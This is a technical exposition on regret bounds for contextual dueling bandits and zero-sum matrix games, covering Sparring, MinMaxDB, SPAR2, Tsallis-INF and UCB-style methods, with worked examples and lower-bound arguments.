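Halving ε multiplies the number of calls by 16. Each call trains a classifier on all the exploration data, and Ŵ may mix as many policies as there were calls. Both algorithms are efficient in theory, because their computation grows polynomially, but even with five options they are far from practical unless they need many fewer steps than the bounds allow.

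### The price in regret

An exploration round can add up to 1 to dueling regret, and each later round adds about ε. Leaving out constants, the total is

m + T · K √(ln(|Π|/δ)/m).

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when m = K^(2/3) T^(2/3) ln(|Π|/δ)^(1/3), so regret is also of this order.

With K = 5, T = 10⁶ and a logarithm of 20, this bound is about 79,000, compared with 10,000 for Sparring Exp4.P. The ratio between the two grows slowly, in proportion to T^(1/6). The bound is larger because the learner explores all options equally often, even after one has lost hundreds of duels.

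A logarithm of 20 corresponds to only about five million policies if δ = 0.01. A computer can easily store that many weights, so Sparring Exp4.P is the better choice for a class of this size. The oracle algorithms become useful for classes too large to list, such as the 4 × 10¹⁹ decision trees.

### An efficient √T method, if the model is right

The 2015 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm could have regret of order √T. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, showed that one can, under an extra assumption called realisability. Their learner has a class F of functions, each of which assigns a preference matrix to every context, and the assumption is that one function in F gives the true average preferences.

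Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, replaces the classifier with an online regression oracle, a program that predicts the margin for any context and pair of options and learns from each outcome. In every round, MinMaxDB collects the predictions into a matrix Ŷ and looks for a distribution p such that every option a satisfies

Σ_b Ŷ(a,b) p(b) + 2/(γ p(a)) ≤ 5K/γ.

The algorithm then draws both options independently from p. The sum is a's predicted margin over p, so no option can be predicted to beat p by much. The second term is large when p(a) is small, so p can give an option a low probability only if that option is predicted to lose clearly. γ controls how strictly this applies, and a larger γ means less exploration.

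In the running example with correct predictions, the von Neumann winner (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) satisfies the condition for any γ. All three predicted margins are zero, so the condition only requires each probability to be at least 2/15. If we add option D, which loses to the other three by 0.5, MinMaxDB still has to try it occasionally, but with γ = 1,000 a probability of about 0.4% is enough. Uniform exploration would draw D a quarter of the time. A p that satisfies the condition always exists, and finding one is a convex optimisation problem with only K unknowns.

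Saha and Krishnamurthy measure best-response regret, which allows a different challenger in every round but chooses it based only on the learner's distribution, not on the draw. In the running example, drawing from w therefore has a best-response regret of 0. A bound on best-response regret also limits dueling regret, because with high probability dueling regret against any finite policy class Π exceeds best-response regret by at most a term of order √(T ln(|Π|/δ)).

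For a finite class F, the best-response regret of MinMaxDB is of order √(KT ln|F|). If the margins are linear functions of d known features, it is of order √(dKT ln(T/d)). Without contexts or any other structure, the bound is √(K³T) up to logarithmic factors, which is K times the bound for sparring, because the regression must estimate roughly K² separate margins.

An online oracle has to predict well on any sequence of examples, which is hard to guarantee for complex models. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) needs only an offline oracle, which fits a model to data already collected. Its regret bound is of order √(dT) for continuous sets of options, up to logarithmic factors. Another version, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression*, gives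 K√T for K options. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also obtains √T regret for a particular family of preference models, but assumes that the options' features are sufficiently diverse.

Realisability is a strong assumption. For example, if F contains only models based on hidden scores and the true preferences form a cycle, no function in F is correct and the guarantee for MinMaxDB no longer holds. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realisability, no learner can keep best-response regret below order T in general. A learner can still reasonably aim for low dueling regret against a policy class, because it only has to match the best policies in the class, even if they are poor.

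### The case without realisability

Saha and Krishnamurthy also explain why the efficient √T-regret algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits do not carry over to dueling bandits. Those algorithms estimate how far every policy falls short of the best one, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. In a dueling bandit, obtaining such estimates can incur very high regret.

Suppose X always beats Y and ties with Z, while Y beats Z by a tiny unknown margin ε. Z's shortfall is then ε, and only duels between Y and Z reveal it. Measuring it to within about 1/√T takes on the order of T such duels, and each pick of Y adds 0.5 to regret because X always beats Y. A learner that always plays X has no regret, whatever the value of ε. The example therefore rules out proofs that require measuring this shortfall, but an efficient algorithm may still exist.

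Sparring avoids these estimates, so one possible route is to spar two efficient algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits. Each would have to handle an adaptive opponent, as the algorithm in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) does. It combines uniform exploration with follow-the-perturbed-leader, makes at most K oracle calls per round, and has regret of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln|Π|)^(1/3), up to a power of ln T.

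They do not discuss duels, but the sparring inequality applies to any algorithm with such a guarantee. Two copies would match the T^(2/3) rate of Dudík and colleagues even if preferences changed. For K = 5 and T = 10⁶, the copies would need about 10 million oracle calls, compared with roughly 8 billion for SparringFPL. But the logarithmic factors are large. With five million policies and a million rounds, the recommended exploration probability is 1, so the copies would only explore.

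*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret √(KT ln|Π|), up to logarithmic factors, using only an optimisation oracle and extra samples of contexts. The theorem requires the losses for every context to be fixed before play begins, so it does not cover a sparring copy, whose losses depend on the other copy's choices. If the theorem were extended to adaptive losses, sparring two copies would give an efficient algorithm with √T regret for dueling bandits without realisability.

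## Winners that use few options: Sparse Sparring and Tsallis-INF

Dudík and colleagues never found a von Neumann winner that mixed more than five search rankers. A learner choosing among 50 rankers may therefore only have to balance three of them and avoid the other 47. If those three were known in advance, it could run Sparring on them alone, with regret of order √(3T) instead of √(50T), about a quarter as much.

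When the winner uses few options, knowing which ones in advance would reduce regret. Sparse Sparring (SPAR2) and Tsallis-INF get much of this reduction without that knowledge. SPAR2 identifies the options the winner doesn't use and removes them, while Tsallis-INF keeps every option but picks the unused ones less and less often. With either method, regret over T rounds still grows like √T when the winner is a true mixture, and no algorithm can avoid this in general.

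### Sparse Sparring: removing options for good

*Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) introduced SPAR2 for problems without contexts and with fixed preferences. SPAR2 estimates every margin and keeps a confidence interval around each estimate, which narrows with more duels. It removes an option once the intervals show that the option cannot belong to the winner's support. The remaining options keep sparring, which improves the estimates. According to Hilgendorf, the sparring uses two copies of Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3.

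In the running example, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.6. A fourth option, D, loses to all three by 0.5. No winner can use an option that loses to every member of the top cycle, so to rule out D the learner only has to establish that it loses to A, B and C. After n duels between two options, the average outcome is within √(15.2/n) of the true margin with 99.9% confidence, so about 61 duels against each of the three are enough. Each duel adds 0.25 to the regret on the reference scale, so removing D adds about 46.

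Other options are harder to rule out. Suppose option E loses to A by 0.3 and to B by 0.1, but beats C by 0.84. The von Neumann winner w = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) beats E by

0.3/3 + 0.1/2 − 0.84/6 = 0.01,

so E is not in the support. But E does beat one of the three options, so the directions of the wins do not settle the matter. The learner has to estimate E's margins and the weights of w accurately enough to tell 0.01 from zero, which takes on the order of 10,000 duels.

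### The constant in the SPAR2 bound

If the winner is unique and uses s options, the regret of SPAR2 is of order

√(sT) + C(P),

up to logarithmic factors. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe C(P) as a constant that depends on the duel probabilities but not on T. It covers the one-off cost of finding the support. The examples of D and E suggest what makes it large: many unused options, or unused options that the winner barely beats.

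The constant C(P) is the larger term in the bound until T reaches about C(P)²/s. If C(P) were 10,000 and s were 3, this would take 33 million rounds, though with 50 options the bound would fall below √(KT) after about 3.5 million. SPAR2 is therefore attractive for a busy search engine, but in a study with a few thousand duels the √(sT) term matters very little.

Uniqueness matters because, by a standard result on zero-sum games, a unique winner beats every unused option by a strictly positive margin, which enough duels will eventually reveal. Without uniqueness, the margin can be zero. For instance, if the list contains an exact copy of A, one winner uses only A and another uses only the copy, and no amount of data can justify removing A or the copy.

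The theorem still holds when there are near-ties, but its constant can be enormous. Related work also often assumes uniqueness. For example, *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses a Bayesian method for noisy matrix games and leaves games with several equilibria as an open problem.

### Tsallis-INF: a slower fall in probability

Zimmert and Seldin designed Tsallis-INF for ordinary bandits. Ito and colleagues let two copies of it play each other in an arbitrary zero-sum game, which is sparring when the game is a preference game.

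Each copy estimates losses as Exp3 does, except that a defeat counts as 2 instead of 1. Losing with option a therefore adds 2/p(a) to its running total S(a). In round t the copy then chooses the distribution p that minimises

Σₐ p(a) S(a) + ψ(p)/ηₜ, where ψ(p) = −2 Σₐ √p(a) and ηₜ = 1/(2√t).

The first term favours options with low estimated losses. The second, the regulariser, is a penalty that keeps the distribution from concentrating too quickly on the option that currently looks best. It is a form of Tsallis entropy, a measure of spread from statistical physics, and its influence relative to the data shrinks as t grows.

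Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(a) = 4t / (S(a) + λ)²,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the three options of the running example start level and a copy loses its first duel with B. B's estimated loss is 6, and its probability drops from 33% to 8%. If the options were still level after 1,000 rounds, the same loss would only lower B's probability to 31%.

In Exp3 an option's probability falls exponentially with S(a), whereas in Tsallis-INF it falls only with the square. This slower fall lets Tsallis-INF use a higher learning rate. With the usual learning rate η for a run of T rounds, Exp3 barely reduces an option's probability until its total loss exceeds the best option's by about 1/η. That gap is of order √(KT), apart from a logarithmic factor, and by then the regret is already of that order.

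Tsallis-INF reacts sooner. If the other copy plays close to w, an option that loses to w by Δ has an S(a) that is behind by about Δt after t rounds, so p(a) is roughly 4/(Δ²t). For option D, with Δ = 0.5, this probability is around 0.16% after 10,000 rounds and 0.0016% after a million. Summing 4/(Δ²t) over T rounds gives about (4/Δ²) ln T picks. Each pick loses Δ, so the total loss is about (4/Δ) ln T. This calculation ignores the noise in the loss estimates, but it explains where the logarithm comes from.

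### Two bounds for self-play

Ito and colleagues prove two bounds on each copy's external regret, both of the form c₁ log T + √(c₂T). Dueling regret is at most half the sum of the two copies' external regrets, so both bounds also apply to dueling bandits.

In a preference game, the first bound is of order

√((2s − 2)T) + ω log T, where ω = Σ 1/Δ_d.

The sum is over the unused options, and Δ_d is the margin by which w beats option d. Apart from T, the square-root term depends only on the size of the support, and it is √(4T) when the support has three options. The logarithmic term is the regret from learning to avoid the unused options.

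The second bound also takes account of how evenly the winner spreads its weight. Its square-root term is of order γ√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, where

γ = Σₐ √w(a) − 1.

γ is 0 for a single option, 0.69 for the running example, and 0.73 for an equal mixture of three options. A winner with weights of 98%, 1% and 1% has a γ of only 0.19, although it also uses three options. If there are several winners, γ is the largest value among them.

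The drawback is a second term of order (K/c) log T, where the constant c measures how quickly a strategy becomes exploitable as it moves away from equilibrium. If a pair of strategies is at distance z from the equilibria, best replies to the two strategies must gain at least cz in total. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A positive c always exists, but it can be tiny.

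In a three-option cycle, uneven weights come with a small c. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so weights of 98%, 1% and 1% require one large margin and two small ones. For example, B could beat C by 0.98, while A beats B and C beats A by only 0.01 each. A player that always picks B is then almost as far from w as possible, but the best reply gains only 0.01, so c is at most about 0.005. With all other constants dropped, the second bound is lower than the first only after about a billion rounds.

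Ito and colleagues tested the second bound on a two-by-two game where the same trade-off arises. The row player's payoffs are 0 and 3ε in the first row, and 1 − ε and 2ε in the second. As ε shrinks, both players' equilibrium strategies approach a single action, γ falls like √ε, and 1/c grows like 1/ε. The bound's two terms balance when ε = T^(−1/3), giving a predicted regret of order T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

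The experiments compared Tsallis-INF with Exp3 and UCB1, a standard algorithm for fixed rewards, using 512 trials for each value of T. The regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to the predicted rate. The regret of Exp3 and UCB1 was consistent with their known bounds, which are of order √T and T respectively. After a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000.

However, the experiment uses a different game for each T because ε depends on T. In a fixed game with a mixed equilibrium, the √T term in the bound eventually dominates. The two-by-two game is also not a preference game, but the uneven cycle above behaves the same way if its two small margins are T^(−1/3).

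### How the regret limits itself

The proof of the first bound uses a technique called self-bounding. Let R be the sum of the two copies' external regrets, and let N_d be the expected number of times that the two copies pick an unused option d.

R cannot be small if the copies often pick unused options. Comparing both copies with w, the terms for the duels actually played cancel as before. Options in the support tie with w, while each pick of d loses Δ_d to it. Therefore

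R ≥ Σ_d Δ_d N_d.

The other half of the argument is an upper bound on the regret of a single copy, which holds however the opponent behaves. It is at most 19 times the expected value of

Σₜ (1/√t) Σ √pₜ(a),

where the inner sum leaves out one option of our choice. Leave out an option in the support. The other s − 1 options in the support then contribute at most 2√((s − 1)T), because the square roots of s − 1 probabilities add up to at most √(s − 1), and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T.

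For the unused options, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each contribution to about √(N_d log T). Applying the inequality again across the options gives

Σ_d √(N_d log T) ≤ √(ω log T · Σ_d Δ_d N_d) ≤ √(ω R log T).

The last step uses the lower bound on R, so R now appears on both sides. Dropping constants, we have

R ≤ √((s − 1)T) + √(ω R log T).

At least one of the two terms on the right is at least R/2. If the first is, then R is at most 2√((s − 1)T). If the second is, squaring and dividing by R gives R ≤ 4ω log T. Either way, R is at most of the order of the first bound.

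Intuitively, unused options can cause a lot of regret only if the copies pick them often, but the copies pick them less as their losses grow. Inside the support, every option ties with w, so a copy can play these options in the wrong proportions without losing to w. Nothing then pushes the copy to correct the proportions, and this part of the regret remains of order √T.

### When one option beats all the others

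With a Condorcet winner, s is 1 and the √T term disappears. Regret is then of order

Σ_d (log T)/Δ_d,

where Δ_d is the margin by which the Condorcet winner beats option d. This matches the logarithmic bound that Saha and Gaillard had proved for sparring in 2022. Theirs is a "best-of-both-worlds" result, because the same algorithm also keeps regret of order √(KT) if preferences change arbitrarily, and the learner does not need to know in advance which case it faces.

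Ito and colleagues extend this to general zero-sum games, where the two worlds are self-play and an arbitrary opponent. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) takes this case further. Ito and colleagues also show that the logarithmic bound is the best possible in one sense. For any set of gaps up to 1/4, there is a game with those gaps in which every algorithm with reliably low regret has regret of at least this order, even if it controls both players. In the dueling version of that game, the margin between two options is the difference between their gaps, so the preferences come from hidden utilities and contain no cycle.

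On other matrices, a learner that chooses both sides of the duel may do better. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, calculate how much regret it takes to rule out each inferior option, and let the learner choose the most informative opponent for it. Suppose the Condorcet winner beats X and Y by 0.1 each, while Y beats X by 0.8. Ruling out X by dueling it against the winner adds about 10 ln T to the regret, because such a narrow margin takes many duels to detect. Dueling it against Y adds only about 0.27 ln T. Over a million rounds, these come to about 138 and 4. Two sparring copies cannot arrange such duels deliberately, because each picks its option without access to the other's choice.

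A Condorcet winner also makes the final distribution safe to deploy. The full regret bound for Tsallis-INF includes a negative term, −2√T · D, where D measures the distance between the final distribution and the strategy under comparison. If that strategy is the Condorcet winner, the two copies' combined regret cannot be negative, so 2√T · D cannot exceed the positive part of the bound, which is of order ω log T. D therefore shrinks at least as fast as (ω log T)/√T. Since D is at least the sum of the square roots of the probabilities on all the other options, those probabilities go to zero as T grows.

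The same step fails for a mixed winner because the positive part is then of order √T, and dividing by √T leaves a constant, which does not establish convergence.

The learner can also take the option that each copy picked most often. Ito and colleagues prove that this identifies the pure equilibrium with probability at least 3/4 after on the order of ω/Δ_min rounds, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote raises the probability further. With 50 options and gaps of 0.1, ω/Δ_min is about 5,000.

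An existing algorithm, Midsearch, can need fewer rounds, by a factor of up to about √K. It has to control both players, which would be a drawback in most games, but in a dueling bandit the learner makes both picks anyway. However, Midsearch is designed only to identify the equilibrium and has no regret guarantee.

Ito and colleagues tested whether Tsallis-INF falls behind the optimum without limit as the smallest gap shrinks, as earlier experiments had suggested it might. They used a game with 256 actions per player and ran 512 trials for each setting, keeping most gaps at 0.1 and varying the smallest one. As the smallest gap shrank, the number of rounds relative to the optimum rose and then fell. It peaked when the smallest gap was 1/20 of the others, close to the predicted 1/17.

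### What a small support saves

The next table compares the terms for K = 50 options and a support of s = 3, with constants dropped. The last two rows show the logarithmic term of Tsallis-INF for both copies, 2ω log₂(KT/ω²), assuming w beats all 47 unused options by the same margin.

| Term | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparring, √(KT) | 7,100 | 71,000 |
| SPAR2, √(sT), without its constant | 1,700 | 17,000 |
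| Tsallis-INF, √(4T) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Tsallis-INF, logarithmic term, margins of 0.5 | 2,300 | 3,600 |
| Tsallis-INF, logarithmic term, margins of 0.1 | 7,400 | 14,000 |

A small support makes the square-root term of the regret about four times smaller, but the saving in total regret is clear only in long runs. After a million rounds, the logarithmic term of Tsallis-INF is slightly larger than its square-root term for margins of 0.5, and for margins of 0.1 the two terms add up to more than √(KT). After 100 million rounds, the total is about a third of √(KT) for margins of 0.5 and about half for margins of 0.1.

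These figures are useful for comparing growth rates but do not predict actual regret. The proven bounds have much larger constants, including the factor of 19, which Ito and colleagues say a finer analysis could reduce.

The difference between √(sT) and √(4T) is too small to matter when constants are unknown. But Tsallis-INF is much simpler than SPAR2, limits each copy's regret separately, and does not need a unique winner. It also keeps its √(KT) guarantee when the unused options are hard to distinguish from the rest, or when preferences change.

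Copies still reduce the benefit, though they no longer break the theorem. If there are several winners, s is the number of options in the winner with the largest support. Ten copies each of A, B and C give a support of 30, and √(58T) is about 7,600 after a million rounds. On a leaderboard with many near-identical models, merging the duplicates first would be better.

### Why a √T term remains when the winner is mixed

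The √(KT) lower bound for dueling bandits comes from problems in which the best option is only slightly better than the others. A mixed winner creates a different difficulty, which remains even when every margin is large and the learner knows which options to use.

The argument follows the usual method for proving lower bounds in bandit problems. It compares two versions of the running example. C beats A by 0.6 + ε in the "high" version and by 0.6 − ε in the "low" version, where ε = 0.5/√T, or 0.0005 for a million rounds. The other margins stay at 0.2 and 0.4.

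A million duels are not enough to tell the versions apart reliably. Only duels between A and C provide information, and C wins 80.025% of them in the high version and 79.975% in the low one. Even if the learner played no other pair, C's expected number of wins would differ by only 500 between the versions, while chance would typically move it by about 400. The best possible guess would be wrong in more than a quarter of runs.

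The versions do have different von Neumann winners. B's weight is about 50.02% in the high version and 49.98% in the low one. To see that no compromise works well for both, let f(a) be the share of picks that go to option a, and consider what three challengers would gain per round:

- C in the high version gains (0.6 + ε) f(A) − 0.4 f(B).
- A in the low version gains 0.2 f(B) − (0.6 − ε) f(C).
- B in either version gains 0.4 f(C) − 0.2 f(A).

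Now average these gains using the weights of w, which are 1/6 for C, 1/3 for A and 1/2 for B. Everything without an ε cancels, leaving

ε (f(A) + 2 f(C))/6.

Some challenger gains at least this much. For frequencies close to w, f(A) + 2f(C) is about 2/3, so dueling regret in one of the versions is at least about εT/9, or √T/18. The learner could make the average small by almost always picking B, but A would then gain nearly 0.2 per round.

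After a million rounds, √T/18 is about 56. If the learner guesses the version and plays its winner instead of compromising, a wrong guess gives a regret of about 167 or 333, depending on the version. All these figures double when T is four times as large, because ε is then half as large. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret is therefore of order √T in at least one version.

A constant that depends on the matrix, such as ω, doesn't make logarithmic regret possible in both versions. The constant would have to differ enormously between two almost identical matrices, and neither has an unused option or a narrow margin that could make the constant large.

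The same small change does no harm when there is a Condorcet winner. If one option beats all the others by 0.2, it still beats them after a margin moves by 0.0005. The learner only has to identify the best option, which it can do quickly. A mixed winner changes whenever the margins change, so the learner has to keep estimating them. After T rounds its estimates are off by about 1/√T, and an error of that size in every round adds up to about √T.

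The closest published results concern the number of rounds needed to find an approximate equilibrium. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves game-dependent lower bounds for the case where one player has only two actions. Ito and colleagues note that the matching number of rounds for an error of ε is roughly a game-dependent constant divided by ε², which corresponds to their own √T term.

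The same link holds for dueling regret, which is T times the error of the learner's overall frequencies. If reaching an error of ε takes 1/ε² rounds, regret cannot be much below √T. But the theorem is for games with two actions, and a preference game without ties needs at least three options for the winner to be a true mixture, so the theorem does not directly cover that case.

Zhang cites a lower bound of order √T on Nash regret that holds even when the games are limited to a fixed, finite set of two-by-two games. This bound applies when a player cannot see the opponent's action, but in the argument with two versions of the running example, the learner sees both picks, as in a dueling bandit.

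The √T comes from the noise in the duels. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) studies deterministic learners that receive exact feedback instead of random outcomes. The best achievable regret in this setting is of order √(log m · log n) for a wide range of game sizes, where m and n are the two players' numbers of options. With 50 options each, this expression is about 4, and it does not grow with the number of rounds.

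## When an outside opponent picks the other option

In many games the learner picks one side of the duel and an opponent picks the other. For example, a firm chooses its offer while a rival chooses a competing one. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the example of a network defender who doesn't know how likely each defence is to detect each kind of attack, and must learn this while an attacker is trying to get in.

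The measure here is Nash regret, the total margin by which the learner loses to an opponent who may know the whole matrix and the learner's probabilities. The learner sees how its options do against C only when the opponent picks C, whereas a dueling bandit can play B against C whenever it needs to estimate the margin between them.

In February 2026, *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* introduced the terms "informed" feedback, where the learner sees the opponent's option as well as the outcome, and "uninformed" feedback, where it sees only the outcome. Exp3 needs only the outcome, but most of the algorithms below also use the opponent's option.

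### Optimism about every entry

O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted the upper confidence bound (UCB) method from ordinary bandits, which acts as if every uncertain quantity were as good as the data allow. Let the learner have n options and the opponent m. In each round, matrix-game UCB does the following:

1. It averages the outcomes seen so far for each pair of options, using 0 for pairs that have never come up.
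2. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln(2T²nm)/N) to each average, where N is the number of times the pair has come up (or 1 if it never has).
3. It computes an equilibrium strategy for this optimistic matrix and draws its option from that strategy.

With high probability, no entry of the optimistic matrix is below the true one, so the value of the optimistic game is at least the true value. The learner can fall short only when play lands on a pair whose optimistic entry is too high, and the size of the bonus limits the shortfall. Every such visit also shrinks the bonus. For payoffs between 0 and 1, adding up the bonuses gives a Nash regret of at most

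1 + 2√(nmT ln(2nmT²)),

which is of order √(nmT) apart from the logarithm.

This bound is worse than Exp3's, which does not depend on the number of opposing options. With three options each and a million rounds, this bound is about 33,000, compared with 2,600 for Exp3. But in experiments by O'Donoghue and colleagues, matrix-game UCB easily beat Exp3 when the two played rock-paper-scissors against each other for 1,000 rounds. In their random game with ten options against five, where the opponent always gave the most damaging reply, UCB earned 0.30 per round and Exp3 earned 0.18.

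Thompson sampling earned only 0.03 in the same game. This method draws a random matrix that fits the data and plays an equilibrium strategy for it, so it is sometimes too pessimistic. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how an opponent can exploit this with the following payoffs to the learner:

| Learner's option | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows everything except r, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. It should always pick option 1 if r is 1, and pick each option half of the time if r is −1. Suppose r is 1 and the opponent always picks its option 2, so the learner never learns r. In half of the rounds, Thompson sampling guesses that r is −1, and it picks option 2 in half of those. It therefore loses 250 per 1,000 rounds for as long as the game lasts. An optimistic learner assumes that r is 1, always picks option 1 and loses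 nothing.

### Easy games where √T regret remains

In an ordinary bandit with fixed rewards, UCB has regret of order log T when the gaps between the options are fixed. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret against every opponent in matrix games. Maiti and colleagues then showed that several standard methods have Nash regret of order √T, even in two-by-two games whose payoffs are far apart.

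One of these methods is Hedge, the version of exponential weights for a learner that sees what each of its options would have earned. Take this game:

| Learner's option | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The value of the game is 0.5, and the learner can earn this against either opposing option by picking option 1 two thirds of the time. But if the opponent picks each of its options half of the time, both of the learner's options earn 0.5 on average. Hedge bases its choices only on these rewards, so it also picks each option about half of the time.

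Suppose the opponent picks its option 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(100√T). The learner's option 1 then earns 1/(200√T) more than 0.5 per round on average, and its option 2 earns 1/(100√T) less. An equal mixture falls short of 0.5 by 1/(400√T) per round, or √T/400 in total. Over a million rounds, the tilt adds only 10 to the expected number of times the opponent picks option 1, while chance typically moves that number by about 500, so Hedge cannot detect the tilt reliably. The loss over those rounds is only 2.5, but it doubles whenever T quadruples.

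Another natural method is to estimate the matrix and play an equilibrium strategy for the estimate. After t rounds the estimates are off by about 1/√t, and an opponent who knows the true matrix can exploit the error in every round. Maiti and colleagues prove that any method that ignores the opponent's picks has this problem, even if it receives a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round.

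Matrix-game UCB uses the opponent's picks, but it can fail even when the outcomes contain no noise. Suppose the learner earns 2/3 if both players pick option 1, 1/3 if both pick option 2, and 0 otherwise. The value is 2/9, and the learner should pick option 1 a third of the time. The opponent plays close to its equilibrium strategy for about half of the rounds. In the rounds where the learner picked option 2, the opponent has then picked option 2 about twice as often as option 1. The rarer pair has the larger bonus, so UCB overestimates the learner's payoff from playing option 2 against option 1. As a result, it picks option 1 too rarely, by about √(log T / T). The opponent now switches to option 1 for good. UCB corrects its mixture by only about T^(−3/2) per round, so the shortfall lasts for a constant fraction of the game and regret is of order √(T log T).

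### Reacting to the opponent's picks

To exploit an error in the learner's strategy, an opponent has to favour certain options, and a learner that sees the opponent's picks can respond. The algorithms of Maiti and colleagues start from an estimated equilibrium strategy and, after every round, shift a little probability towards the options that do well against the opponent's latest pick.

The table above shows why this works. Let the learner pick option 1 with probability 2/3 + e, where e is its current error. It then earns 0.5 + 0.75e if the opponent picks option 1, and 0.5 − 0.75e if the opponent picks option 2. Suppose the learner raises e by 0.75η after the opponent picks option 1 and lowers it by 0.75η after option 2, for some small step size η. In either case e² changes by 2η times the learner's surplus over 0.5, plus 0.56η². Adding this up over T rounds gives

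total loss ≤ e₀²/(2η) + 0.28ηT,

where e₀ is the error at the start.

Suppose the learner has estimated its equilibrium strategy to within e₀ = 0.01 and uses η = 0.0001. Over the next 10,000 rounds, it loses at most 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78, whatever the opponent does. If it kept the estimated strategy fixed, it could lose 75. The opponent can still profit from the error at first, but the opponent's picks push the learner's strategy past the correct value, and from then on the same picks lose.

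Both the starting estimate and the adjustments matter. A learner with no estimate starts with an error that does not shrink with T, so its best step size is about 1/√T and both terms of the bound are of order √T. A good estimate allows a much smaller step. After each stretch of play, the learner can re-estimate the matrix and start a new stretch twice as long, with a smaller starting error. The whole game takes about log T stretches. Each has a loss of order log T once the algorithm allows for estimation errors, so the total loss is of order log² T.

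The full algorithm has an opening phase that finds out which options the equilibrium uses. If the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round, the log² T bound holds for games of any size with a constant that depends on the game. When the learner sees only the outcome and the opponent's option, Maiti and colleagues prove a bound for two-by-two games of order

(log T)/Δ³ + (log² T)/Δ²,

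where Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column. In the game above Δ is 0.5. With Δ = 0.01, the factor in front of log T is a million.

They also tested the algorithms in two settings. In the first, the learner saw a noisy version of the whole matrix in games with 10 to 100 options per player, and the opponent always gave the most damaging reply. These runs lasted up to 10 million rounds. The second used outcome-only payoff feedback, the two-by-two game on which UCB fails, three different opponents and up to 100 million rounds. They plotted log regret against log T, so regret of order √T appears as a line with slope 1/2. The slopes for Hedge, the estimated equilibrium, UCB and Exp3 approached 1/2. The slopes for the new algorithms kept falling, as expected if regret is polylogarithmic, meaning bounded by a power of log T. The new algorithms' advantage appeared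 only in long runs.

### Why the learner must see the opponent's option

None of this works with uninformed feedback. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* explains why with a pair of games. In each, one of the learner's two options is good and the other is bad, but the learner does not know which. The good option wins half the time whatever the opponent plays. The bad one also wins half the time against the opponent's option 1, but always loses to option 2. The value is zero because the learner can always play the good option.

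If the opponent picks option 2 at random in one round out of 1,000, over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bad option's average payoff is −0.001. A learner that sees only wins and losses needs on the order of a million duels to detect this, and the paper's argument gives a loss of at least √T/12, or about 83, in one of the two games.

An informed learner can ignore every round except those in which the opponent picked option 2. In those rounds the good option wins half the time and the bad one never wins, so a dozen or so are enough to tell them apart. If the game lasts 100 million rounds and the opponent picks option 2 once in 10,000, the uninformed learner's loss rises to about 830, while the informed learner still needs only about a dozen of these rounds.

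Whether a real learner has this information depends on the application. A firm can usually see a rival's prices. But Maiti and colleagues point out that a ride-sharing firm may observe the results of its competitor's decisions without knowing how the competitor matched riders with drivers.

### External regret cannot be polylogarithmic

Maiti and colleagues also prove that faster rates are impossible for external regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed option against the opponent's actual picks. In any two-by-two game whose unique equilibrium mixes both options, some opponent forces external regret of order √T, even if the learner knows the matrix exactly.

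In the game with payoffs 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 1, suppose the opponent picks its option 1 with probability either 1/2 + 1/√T or 1/2 − 1/√T, and the learner doesn't know which. The equilibrium strategy earns 0.5 per round in both cases, so its Nash regret is zero. But always picking option 1 would have earned 0.5√T more in total in the first case, and always picking option 2 would have earned √T more in the second. After a million rounds, these amounts are 500 and 1,000. Even a learner that knows the payoff matrix can't tell the two cases apart early enough to choose the right option, because the uncertainty is about the opponent.

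*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows an equilibrium strategy in advance. When the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the known strategy by at most 1. Its external regret also grows at the usual √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, so it can win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who plays badly.

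The learner mixes the known strategy with a bandit algorithm, which starts with a tiny weight. When the data suggest that the known strategy is missing large gains, the learner doubles that weight and starts a new phase. By its own estimates, it can lose at most 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. It leaves a phase only after gaining at least as much as it could have lost in that phase. By the third phase, it has therefore gained at least 3 and can lose at most 4, so its net loss is at most 1.

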